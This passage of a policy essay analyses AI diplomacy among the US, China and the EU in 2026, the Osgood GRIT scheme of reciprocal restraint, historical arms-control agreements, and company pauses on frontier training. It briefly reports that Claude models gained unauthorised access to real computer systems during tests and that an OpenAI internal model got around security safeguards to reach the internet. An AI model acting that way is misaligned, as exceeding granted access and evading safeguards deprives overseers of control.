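Xinhua published the English account and a longer one in Chinese. In the Chinese version, Trump's remark uses his term "super intelligence" and Xi's uses the ordinary word for AI. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but neither version lists AI measures in it.

The scope of the military understanding is unclear from Bessent's account. In one interview he referred to "any military decisions", "major military actions" and launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target, while the last might cover only the start of a war. Under any of these wordings, the promise is broader than the one Biden and Xi made, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also weaker evidence of what China accepts, because only the American side has described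 it. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention armed forces.

The press reports of guardrails are weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to Trump's NBC interview, in which he reportedly said that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) similarly reports that the leaders agreed that guardrails were good. The BigGo headline suggests that they agreed to set guardrails up, which is a stronger claim.

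The official texts do not support reports that the United States and China agreed on minimum guardrails. No joint text supports the phrase, and the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) promotes another interview, which Trump gave Fox News from Shenzhen, rather than recording an agreement.

Trump's position has also shifted. In May he wanted "some guardrails", but before the September summit he expected no moves towards them and said China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In November he favoured minimum rules but on the same day rejected strong ones that would control or suppress the technology, BigGo Finance reports. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

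These positions may be compatible, since a president can oppose global regulation and still accept a few narrow understandings with one rival. But a Chinese official preparing the next session of the dialogue can't tell from Trump's remarks whether US negotiators may discuss limits. Leaders are supposed to settle such questions for their officials, but they apparently did not do so in Shenzhen.

### What happened when Putin joined

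Later that day, Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin for about 90 minutes. According to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026), the declaration that followed covered United Nations reform, energy, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks. It did not cover AI, even though Putin had offered to cooperate on governing it and Xi had discussed it with Trump hours earlier. Xi also proposed, in general terms, crisis communication mechanisms among the three countries.

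Three leaders can easily agree on a text by leaving out whatever any of them dislikes. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that the declaration does not mention Ukraine, although Putin and Trump both raised it in the meeting. Croucher is openly scornful of the summit, but the comparison with the 1987 summit is fair. Reagan and Gorbachev named several regional wars in their joint statement that year and welcomed an agreement to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals. The 2026 declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives no date, place or agenda.

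The leaders also repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev first said so jointly in 1985. The five permanent members of the Security Council said it again in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Repeating a principle is evidently not much of a guide to what a government will do next.

Trump had long wanted three-way talks on reducing nuclear arsenals. China has consistently refused because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and the summit did not change its position. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Trump rated the meeting 12 on a scale of zero to 10, which illustrates how much leaders need a summit to look successful.

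One meeting is little evidence about three-way summits in general, and a US-China-EU summit would have different disputes. The EU and China might want firmer language on AI than Trump would accept. But a leader who dislikes a subject could keep it out of the text in the same way, so a three-way summit would be useful only if officials had agreed on most of the text beforehand. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would stay in contact at working level, so officials may yet give the nuclear dialogue some content.

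### The G20 in Miami

The EU is itself a G20 member, so G20 summits can bring together leaders from all three parties. The next summit is scheduled for December 14 and 15 in Doral, near Miami, according to Menéndez's *G20 en Doral*, so as of December 5 it has produced no results. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

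AI is on the programme, at least on paper. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), an unofficial publication with contributions from more than 20 leaders, lists support for "super intelligence" among the themes. The heading concerns innovation rather than danger. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, cited sources who said in July that Washington had cut back the agenda and saw the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

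Even in that meeting, AI will have to compete with trade. The tariff truce between the two countries runs until January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi left its future and a set of tariff cuts to be settled in Miami. They have no such deadline for AI and can put it off for another month without any particular consequence.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

A separate series of summits has dealt with AI since 2023. Host governments invite many countries, companies and researchers, and not every country sends its leader. The United States sent its vice president to Bletchley Park and Paris, and the head of the White House science office to New Delhi.

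| Summit | Main subject | US, China and EU on the main text | Main promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Extreme risks from frontier models | All three signed | A scientific report; testing by governments before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | US and EU signed, China did not | Safety frameworks from companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs and public benefit | China and EU signed, US did not | Money for AI in the public interest |
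| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and development | All three signed | Voluntary programmes |

The summit series grew as its subject broadened. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the declaration at Bletchley Park. The New Delhi declaration had 88 signatories, including two international organisations. The Indian hosts invited the public to a large exhibition and emphasised what AI could do for poorer countries.

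Trump's position in Shenzhen was not new. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance criticised excessive regulation and what he saw as too much worry about safety, and the United States and Britain refused to sign. The American delegation signed in New Delhi, but its leader, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

The United States, China and the EU have agreed on a text only when it required none of them to limit anything. China was also absent from the most practical part of the Bletchley Park summit, when a smaller group of governments and companies met on the second day to discuss testing models before release.

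The most successful summit promise has been the one to produce a scientific report. Yoshua Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared in full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The report has given officials a shared list of dangers, which Xiao uses as the basis for an agenda.

Testing before release has developed slowly. Tanner and colleagues report that the US government's testing centre reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, but not with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order rules out any licensing requirement.

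In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. Each framework was to set thresholds above which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This came close to a restraint commitment, although each company could choose its own thresholds.

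The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their frameworks in the eight days up to the opening in Paris, though xAI's was only a draft. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese.

Publishing a framework did not guarantee that a company would follow the rest of the pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its models, and Google denied it. Neither the British nor the Korean government had a procedure for deciding who was right. The Paris organisers set no new deadline for the companies that had missed the first one.

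## Restraint by example: pledges each side makes on its own

The companies in Seoul made their promises together, in front of governments. In reciprocal unilateral restraint, one government moves first, on its own, so the restraint can begin as soon as its leader decides. But the rival has no obligation to reciprocate and may not believe the announcement.

### Osgood's rules for small concessions

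The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known scheme for this kind of restraint in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought Washington and Moscow distrusted each other too much to bargain well, because each took the other's offers for tricks. He wanted one side to begin with a series of small concessions, and called the method "graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction", or GRIT. Its main rules are:

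1. Keep enough nuclear and conventional strength to deter an attack throughout.
2. Announce each step publicly in advance, as part of a policy of reducing tension.
3. Invite the other side to respond, but let it choose how.
4. Take the step on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything.
5. Continue for a while even without a response.
6. Take bigger steps if the other side responds, and resist firmly if it tries to take advantage.

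Each step has to be visible, because a rival can't respond to restraint it can't see, and limited, because the first mover may get nothing in return. A reversible step lets the first mover stop if the rival doesn't respond, and gives the rival a reason to respond, since the benefit may otherwise disappear. But a step that is very easy to reverse doesn't prove much.

President Kennedy came close to following the scheme in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban eight weeks later. The speech was not the only cause, since the three governments had been discussing a ban for years and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened American and Soviet leaders the previous autumn.

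### When a pledge is evidence of good faith

When a government makes a pledge, its rival has to guess whether the pledge is sincere. Suppose a sincere government values later cooperation at 10, while an insincere one only wants the rival to relax and expects to gain 4 by exploiting that. Suppose also that the rival believes the pledge, and that a government gets 0 if it makes no pledge.

| Cost of the pledge | Result for a sincere government | Result for an insincere government | Who makes the pledge |
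| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Both |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | Both |
| 6 | 4 | −2 | Only the sincere one |
| 11 | −1 | −7 | Neither |

A pledge that costs 6 is therefore good evidence of sincerity, because only a sincere government would find it worthwhile. Any cost between 4 and 10 would work. Game theorists call such a pledge a costly signal.

A pledge can be weaker evidence of sincerity when it also benefits the government at home. If the pledge pleases voters or cancels a weapon the government no longer wanted, the government may give up so little overall that an insincere one would make the same pledge. A promise not to do something the government never planned to do gives up nothing, so it is no evidence of sincerity.

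Hidden breaches are worse, because an insincere government can announce the pledge, carry on in secret and give up nothing. Suppose it still gains 4 if nobody notices but loses 6 if someone exposes the breach. Cheating is then worthwhile on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 40%.

A rival may believe a sincere government's pledge and still not respond. If the pledge means giving up 6 units for a possible gain of 10, it makes sense only if the chance of a response is above 60%. With Osgood's small steps, the government could give up one unit at a time and stop after two if nobody had responded, limiting its loss to 2. An insincere government that stood to gain 4 from the rival's trust would have no reason to start if the rival withheld that trust until the sixth step, because it would have to give up 6. If the rival relaxed after the third step, however, the insincere government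 would have given up only 3 to gain 4.

The most doubtful number for AI is the 4, the value of exploiting a rival's restraint. If doing so could produce a decisive lead worth 12, a pledge would have to require a sacrifice of more than 12 to deter an insincere government from making it, and a sincere government would never sacrifice that much.

### Four pledges and the responses to them

The fastest response came during the US and Soviet nuclear withdrawals of 1991. On September 27, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar promises on artillery, short-range missiles and ships, and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Estimates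 of the Soviet tactical stockpile ranged from roughly 12,000 warheads to more than 20,000, so Moscow had more to withdraw than Washington.

*Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) cites these initiatives as a model for informal restraint between the United States and China. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev that August, the Soviet Union was breaking up, and both governments worried about who would control warheads scattered across its republics. Each had its own reasons to want the weapons withdrawn, which made the pledges weak evidence of good faith but easy to match. The pledges have partly lasted, though the two sides never agreed on inspections, American officials later complained that Russia had not fully carried out its pledges, and outside experts estimate that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000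 tactical warheads.

Gorbachev had been less successful with a pledge that required more sacrifice. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join him. He extended the moratorium several times. In July 1986 the Soviet government let American seismologists, working with an environmental group, set up instruments near its test site in Kazakhstan. The pledge was therefore visible, limited and reversible, as Osgood recommended.

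The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime. The Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests and could easily pause, while the United States needed to continue testing to keep its warheads reliable and develop new ones. The Soviet Union resumed testing on February 26, 1987, after almost 19 months. Even a fully credible signal would probably have failed, because Washington did not want what Gorbachev was offering. The seismologists' visit may have been more useful, because it showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its territory.

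President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons has lasted longest. On November 25, 1969, he announced that the United States would give them up and limit its research to defence, without waiting for other countries to do the same. In 1971 and 1972 the Army destroyed its stocks, including about 100 kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria. Nixon gave up little, since his military advisers considered the weapons unreliable and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks.

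The Soviet government appeared to match him by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, but then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. An anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the American renunciation was a lie too. Because neither side could inspect the other's laboratories, the Soviet Union could break its promise undetected and gave the United States little credit for keeping its own.

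The 2022 US pledge not to carry out destructive tests of missiles fired directly at satellites is much easier to check. Anyone with a good radar can see such a test, so a secret breach is almost impossible. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge on April 18, five months after a Russian test created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track.

By late 2023, 37 states, including the United States, had made the commitment, and 155 had voted for a United Nations resolution supporting it. The three other countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles (Russia, China and India) did not join. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and India abstained. The United States gave up little by pledging, because it had not carried out such a test since 2008 and kept missiles capable of hitting satellites. Most of the other 36 states had no such missiles, so they gave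 up nothing. No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after the pledge, but these tests were already rare, so three years is too short to show much.

### Pledges on AI that outsiders could check

Washington has already tried this with military AI. In February 2023 the State Department issued a declaration of practices that the United States had decided to follow on its own, hoping others would join. Kühn and Williams report that almost 50 states had endorsed it by the end of that year. China was not among them. But the declaration included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons, which Xi accepted in his joint statement with Biden the following year. That may be the closest so far to a matched pledge on AI, though both sides gave up very little.

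Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, explains that informal commitments take less time and fewer resources than treaties and can keep up with changing technology. But governments can easily reverse or ignore them, and they usually come without verification. One government could make each of the following pledges alone.

| Pledge | What outsiders could observe | What could stay hidden |
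| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit the computing power of government-funded training runs | New data centres and power lines in satellite images; chip purchases | What the chips are computing |
| Stop open release of models that fail a published danger test | Whether anyone can download the model | Private sharing with selected users |
| Avoid cyber operations against nuclear command systems | Intrusions that the target detects | Undetected intrusions; who carried out the others |
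| Keep humans in charge of specified military decisions | Published doctrine, exercises and contracts | The software, and how much people defer to it |
| Report serious AI accidents within a set time | Whether the reports match what victims say | Accidents with no outside victims |
| Require companies to wait before using a new model to develop the next one | The law, court cases and inspectors' reports | Violations that inspectors miss |

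The third pledge comes from Péczeli, who suggests that the threat of a response in kind could encourage governments to keep it, though it would be hard to verify. The EU could make some of these pledges for civilian AI, but its member states would have to make the military ones.

The pledge on open release is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the model online. China would give up more than the United States by making it, because open models matter more to Chinese developers, so the same pledge would be a stronger signal from Beijing than from Washington. Either country would give up little by limiting government-funded training, since companies build most frontier models.

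Kühn and Williams insist that informal measures should impose meaningful constraints. They also ask who decides which behaviour is responsible. Chinese officials may see a pledge framed in American terms as an attempt to lock in an American advantage, and Kühn and Williams cite scholars who describe that reaction to earlier US proposals on nuclear arms. Osgood's third rule offers a way round this, because Beijing could respond with a different pledge of its own.

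### The companies' pauses in 2026

Companies have taken bigger steps than governments in 2026, at first because of accidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the changes that followed. The company paused some training and moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

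Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals can learn little about a company's intentions from a pause that an accident more or less forced.

Anthropic's announcement of November 30 was different, because the company said no incident had prompted it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the pace of improvement. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his second essay, in which he says Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to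 improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Anthropic also made three related changes:

- It is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
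- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes this waiting period as an experiment.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

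The training delay follows several of Osgood's rules. It is public, limited and easy to reverse, and Anthropic may extend it if the work is not finished in January, according to 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). But outsiders cannot see whether Anthropic is keeping to it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to employees', who might be able to confirm what its computers were doing. Outsiders can check the release pause without evaluators, since customers would notice a new model.

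### How much one company's delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of the six-week delay the day after Amodei's essay appeared. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime and can use what it learns when training starts.

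The waiting period looks more promising because it would apply to every new frontier model. It would slow the cycle in which each model helps researchers build a better one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, and Lifland estimated the effect on two other milestones.

| Waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
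| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These estimates assume that developers keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. Both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, so they are less independent than they look, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is limited because researchers keep using the best model already in use during each wait, and that model is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level, in which case the waits would total just 84 days.

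Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He is judging the delay by the company's position in the race rather than by when danger arrives, as Lifland does, but the two are connected. If the delay sets back Anthropic's capabilities by only a few days, it gives up very little of the lead over China, so it is a weak signal. The delay could still cost Anthropic a lot of money, because a late product loses customers even when the research behind it is on schedule.

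Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. 爱范儿, a Chinese technology publication, nevertheless called the delay a costly decision for a company that had gone public less than two weeks earlier. One morning's share price is poor evidence of what a delay will cost over a year, but a rival could reasonably suspect that the announcement also benefited Anthropic.

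### Whether rivals will follow

OpenAI responded the same day with proposals instead of a matching delay. Its *People must remain in control of the future* argues for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet. So both leading companies have slowed down within three months, each for its own reasons.

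Amodei expects restraint to spread through a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then become more interested in the same practices. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this is a bad tradeoff, because Anthropic also draws its competitors into a race for superintelligence. The mechanism is even less useful between governments, because few officials choose which government to work for based on its AI policy.

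Anthropic's record shows how fragile a one-sided pledge can be. The first version of its safety policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced the policy with a substantially different version in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the main justification was a collective action problem, since the overall danger depends on every frontier developer and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. A summary by Fudan University cites Anthropic's view that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a coordinated, verified one. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the company's call for a way to slow down was genuine.

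Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development on its own as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

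Their disagreement depends partly on how Beijing would interpret a pause. Anthropic's delay is a poor test of that, because a Chinese official has good reasons to discount it. Anthropic is using the time partly to make its models harder to steal, and its chief executive wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. The American government made no promises, and it had tightened its chip controls two weeks earlier.

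A law would be a clearer signal, because it would bind all American frontier developers and the government could not quietly drop it. Amodei proposes legislation with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's main plan puts international coordination first. Washington could enact such a law for a limited time and announce that renewal would depend partly on what China did.

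Beijing could respond to the law by holding back open release of models that are dangerously good at cyberattacks, and American officials could check for themselves whether it had done so. It would not have to adopt an identical waiting period, which might look like an agreement to stay behind because China trails in capability.

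## Negotiated restraint: limits, exchange and checking

If Washington passed such a law and Beijing responded in its own way, neither could hold the other to its limits. Negotiated restraint puts both sides' limits into one agreement. The negotiators decide what to limit, choose a unit for counting it, and set each party's limit. They also agree on how the parties will check one another and what happens if someone suspects cheating or wants to leave. Choosing the unit causes much of the trouble, because governments tend to build more of whatever it doesn't count.

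### Washington, 1921–22: battleships by the ton

Five naval powers did all of this in twelve weeks at a conference in Washington that opened on November 12, 1921. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had plans for new battleships that they could hardly afford, and Japan's navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. The delegates expected US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes to open with a speech of welcome. He instead told them they had come "not for general resolutions or mutual advice, but for action" (Harding and Hughes, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1921), and proposed that nobody build a battleship for ten years.

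He also proposed scrapping almost 1.9 million tons of ships and named specific ships in his speech, according to the encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Conference*. The United States would give up 845,740 tons, Britain 583,375 and Japan 448,928. The American share included 15 unfinished ships on which the government had already spent a great deal. Unlike the concessions in Osgood's scheme, the American cuts would happen only if the other countries made theirs.

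Hughes proposed a ratio of 10:10:6 for the American, British and Japanese fleets, which the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online calls an "anchor" for the rest of the conference. Japan wanted 7 instead of 6. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would settle for 6, so Hughes could wait for Japan to concede. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific territories, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

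The negotiators also had to agree on how to measure a ship's tonnage. They chose "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, guns and ammunition but without fuel. Britain and the United States had argued that their ships travelled farther and should not have to count the extra fuel against their limits.

| | Battleships and battlecruisers, total tons | Aircraft carriers, total tons |
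| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Hughes proposed limits of 500,000 tons each for the American and British fleets and 300,000 for Japan's. A U.S. Navy history gives these as the agreed limits, but the final figures were higher because Japan refused to scrap the *Mutsu*, a nearly finished battleship that schoolchildren had helped to pay for. Japan kept the ship, and in return the Americans and British each got two additional modern ships.

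The treaty restricted smaller warships much less than battleships. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, but a navy could have as many cruisers as it liked, and navies soon started building them up to those limits. Destroyers and submarines had no limits at all, partly because France would not accept a low ceiling on submarines. The United States, Britain and Japan did not limit these smaller ships until 1930, in a treaty signed in London. In the same treaty, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the powers agreed not to start any replacement battleships before 1937.

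There were no inspectors, but each government had to tell the others when it started a replacement battleship and how much the ship would weigh. Nobody could hide a battleship, because it took about three years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval officers watched. It was easier to hide part of a ship's weight: Japan's *Myōkō*-class cruisers came out nearly a tenth over the limit, and some Italian cruisers were heavier still.

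The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and a party that wanted to end it at that point had to give two years' notice. Japan, whose naval leaders now demanded equality, gave notice on December 29, 1934, which Time reported the whole world had long expected. Between the signing and the end of 1936, the United States, Britain and Japan together began building only two battleships, both British and both allowed by the treaty.

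### Missiles, germs and trade secrets

Three later agreements used very different units, or none.

| | What the parties limited | How they could check | What escaped the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US-Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles; missile defences | Satellites and other remote sensors | Warheads per missile; bombers |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Any germs or toxins without a peaceful purpose | No agreed means | Secret work in any laboratory |
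| US-China cyber promise, 2015 | Theft of business secrets to help companies | Victims, security companies and spies | Undetected theft; theft with an unclear motive |

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile launchers rather than warheads, because satellite photographs could show silos but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower limit because it was ahead in bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not cover. A separate treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, later reduced to one.

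Neither country had to admit inspectors. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms treaties from these agreements onward explicitly allow each side to use its own technical means of observation and forbid the other from interfering with them.

The limit again left a gap, because it counted missile launchers but not warheads. By 1975 the United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, so 550 silos held 1,650 warheads. Checking worked better for missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the missile defence treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied a breach for six years, then admitted it and took the radar down.

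The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recounts that President George W. Bush wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states, a danger that had little to do with Russia, the other party to the treaty.

Negotiators of the biological convention had nothing comparable to count, because the same germs and fermentation tanks can serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. The convention therefore bans them by purpose. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that restrictions on breweries came up in some early proposals. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets hid much of their illegal programme inside a civilian drug agency, and Western governments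 learned the programme's real size only in 1989, when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain.

Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose American military and company secrets.

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by computer to benefit its companies, or knowingly support such theft. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying, so whether an intrusion broke it depended on the motive. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China, and counted more than 60 network intrusions by them in February 2013 and fewer than 10 in May 2016.

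The decline in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before China's promise, so the promise cannot be its only cause. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. Washington also threatened sanctions shortly before the 2015 meeting. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect. By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the promise. The promise probably helped for a while, although the threat of sanctions may have helped more.

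### Three positions on signing anything

R Street uses two of these agreements to argue that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. In its account, Japan left the naval treaty and built warships freely while its rivals' fleets were still within the old limits, and the Soviet Union stayed in the biological weapons convention but cheated. It blames both failures on weak checking and weak penalties for breaking the rules. It expects an AI agreement to fare worse, because a legal research programme looks the same as an illegal one and AI has no measure equivalent to warship tonnage.

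R Street's case on biological weapons is mostly right but needs some corrections. The Soviet programme was already decades old when the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, and Iraq, another of R Street's examples, did not ratify the convention until 1991. The United States also lost less than R Street implies, since Nixon had already renounced the weapons in 1969.

The naval case is weaker. The limits applied until the end of 1936, so R Street is wrong that Japan began unrestricted construction in 1934. Japan's rivals used its notice of withdrawal to prepare. Britain started two new battleships on January 1, 1937, the day after the treaty expired, and the United States started one that October, eight days before Japan began the giant *Yamato*. The American fleet was small partly because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed.

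Later events give R Street a better argument. In 1936 the United States, Britain and France agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan's *Yamato* weighed about 64,000 tons, which Japan kept secret. But the Western powers chose this limit after Japan had left the talks, and their treaty allowed them to build larger ships if a country outside it did.

R Street also leaves out the 1972 missile agreements, whose clearest breach was detected by satellite. The historical record supports R Street's warning about limits that nobody can check, but not its advice to avoid all binding limits.

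Chris McGuire is open to an eventual agreement on limits, but *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts it much later than the Brookings summary of his position suggests. He thinks China is about eight months behind and will not accept real constraints while it hopes to catch up. He therefore wants Washington to close the loopholes in its chip controls and extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then want a deal that put even "modest constraints" on American AI, and might comply for fear of detection. For now, he says, any agreement would be impossible to verify.

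The naval conference offers some support for this. Hughes got his ratio because everyone knew the United States could outbuild the others. But he used that strength to offer at once to scrap American ships, and Japan could see what it would gain. McGuire doesn't explain why a United States with a two-year lead would agree to limit itself. Chinese leaders could reasonably expect it to refuse, and so put everything into catching up.

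A third proposal, from the centre-left Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was to start discussing a slower pace of frontier development at the September talks, without expecting a treaty. American officials would begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take questions. They would then ask outright whether China was open to ways of pacing development. The think tank suggested five results:

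- an emergency line for AI dangers;
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down;
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting;
- a joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public;
- a statement by the two presidents.

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, which wanted the two governments to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The post also said that American rules must first apply to American companies. The Center for American Progress points out that they largely do. Washington had already restricted the release of several American models but no Chinese ones.

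"We can't pause," Bessent said on September 8, because "the Chinese won't pause." The statements the two governments published later that month did not mention pacing. In a commentary that favours parallel steps, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) says that binding, enforceable agreements are "probably not possible right now".

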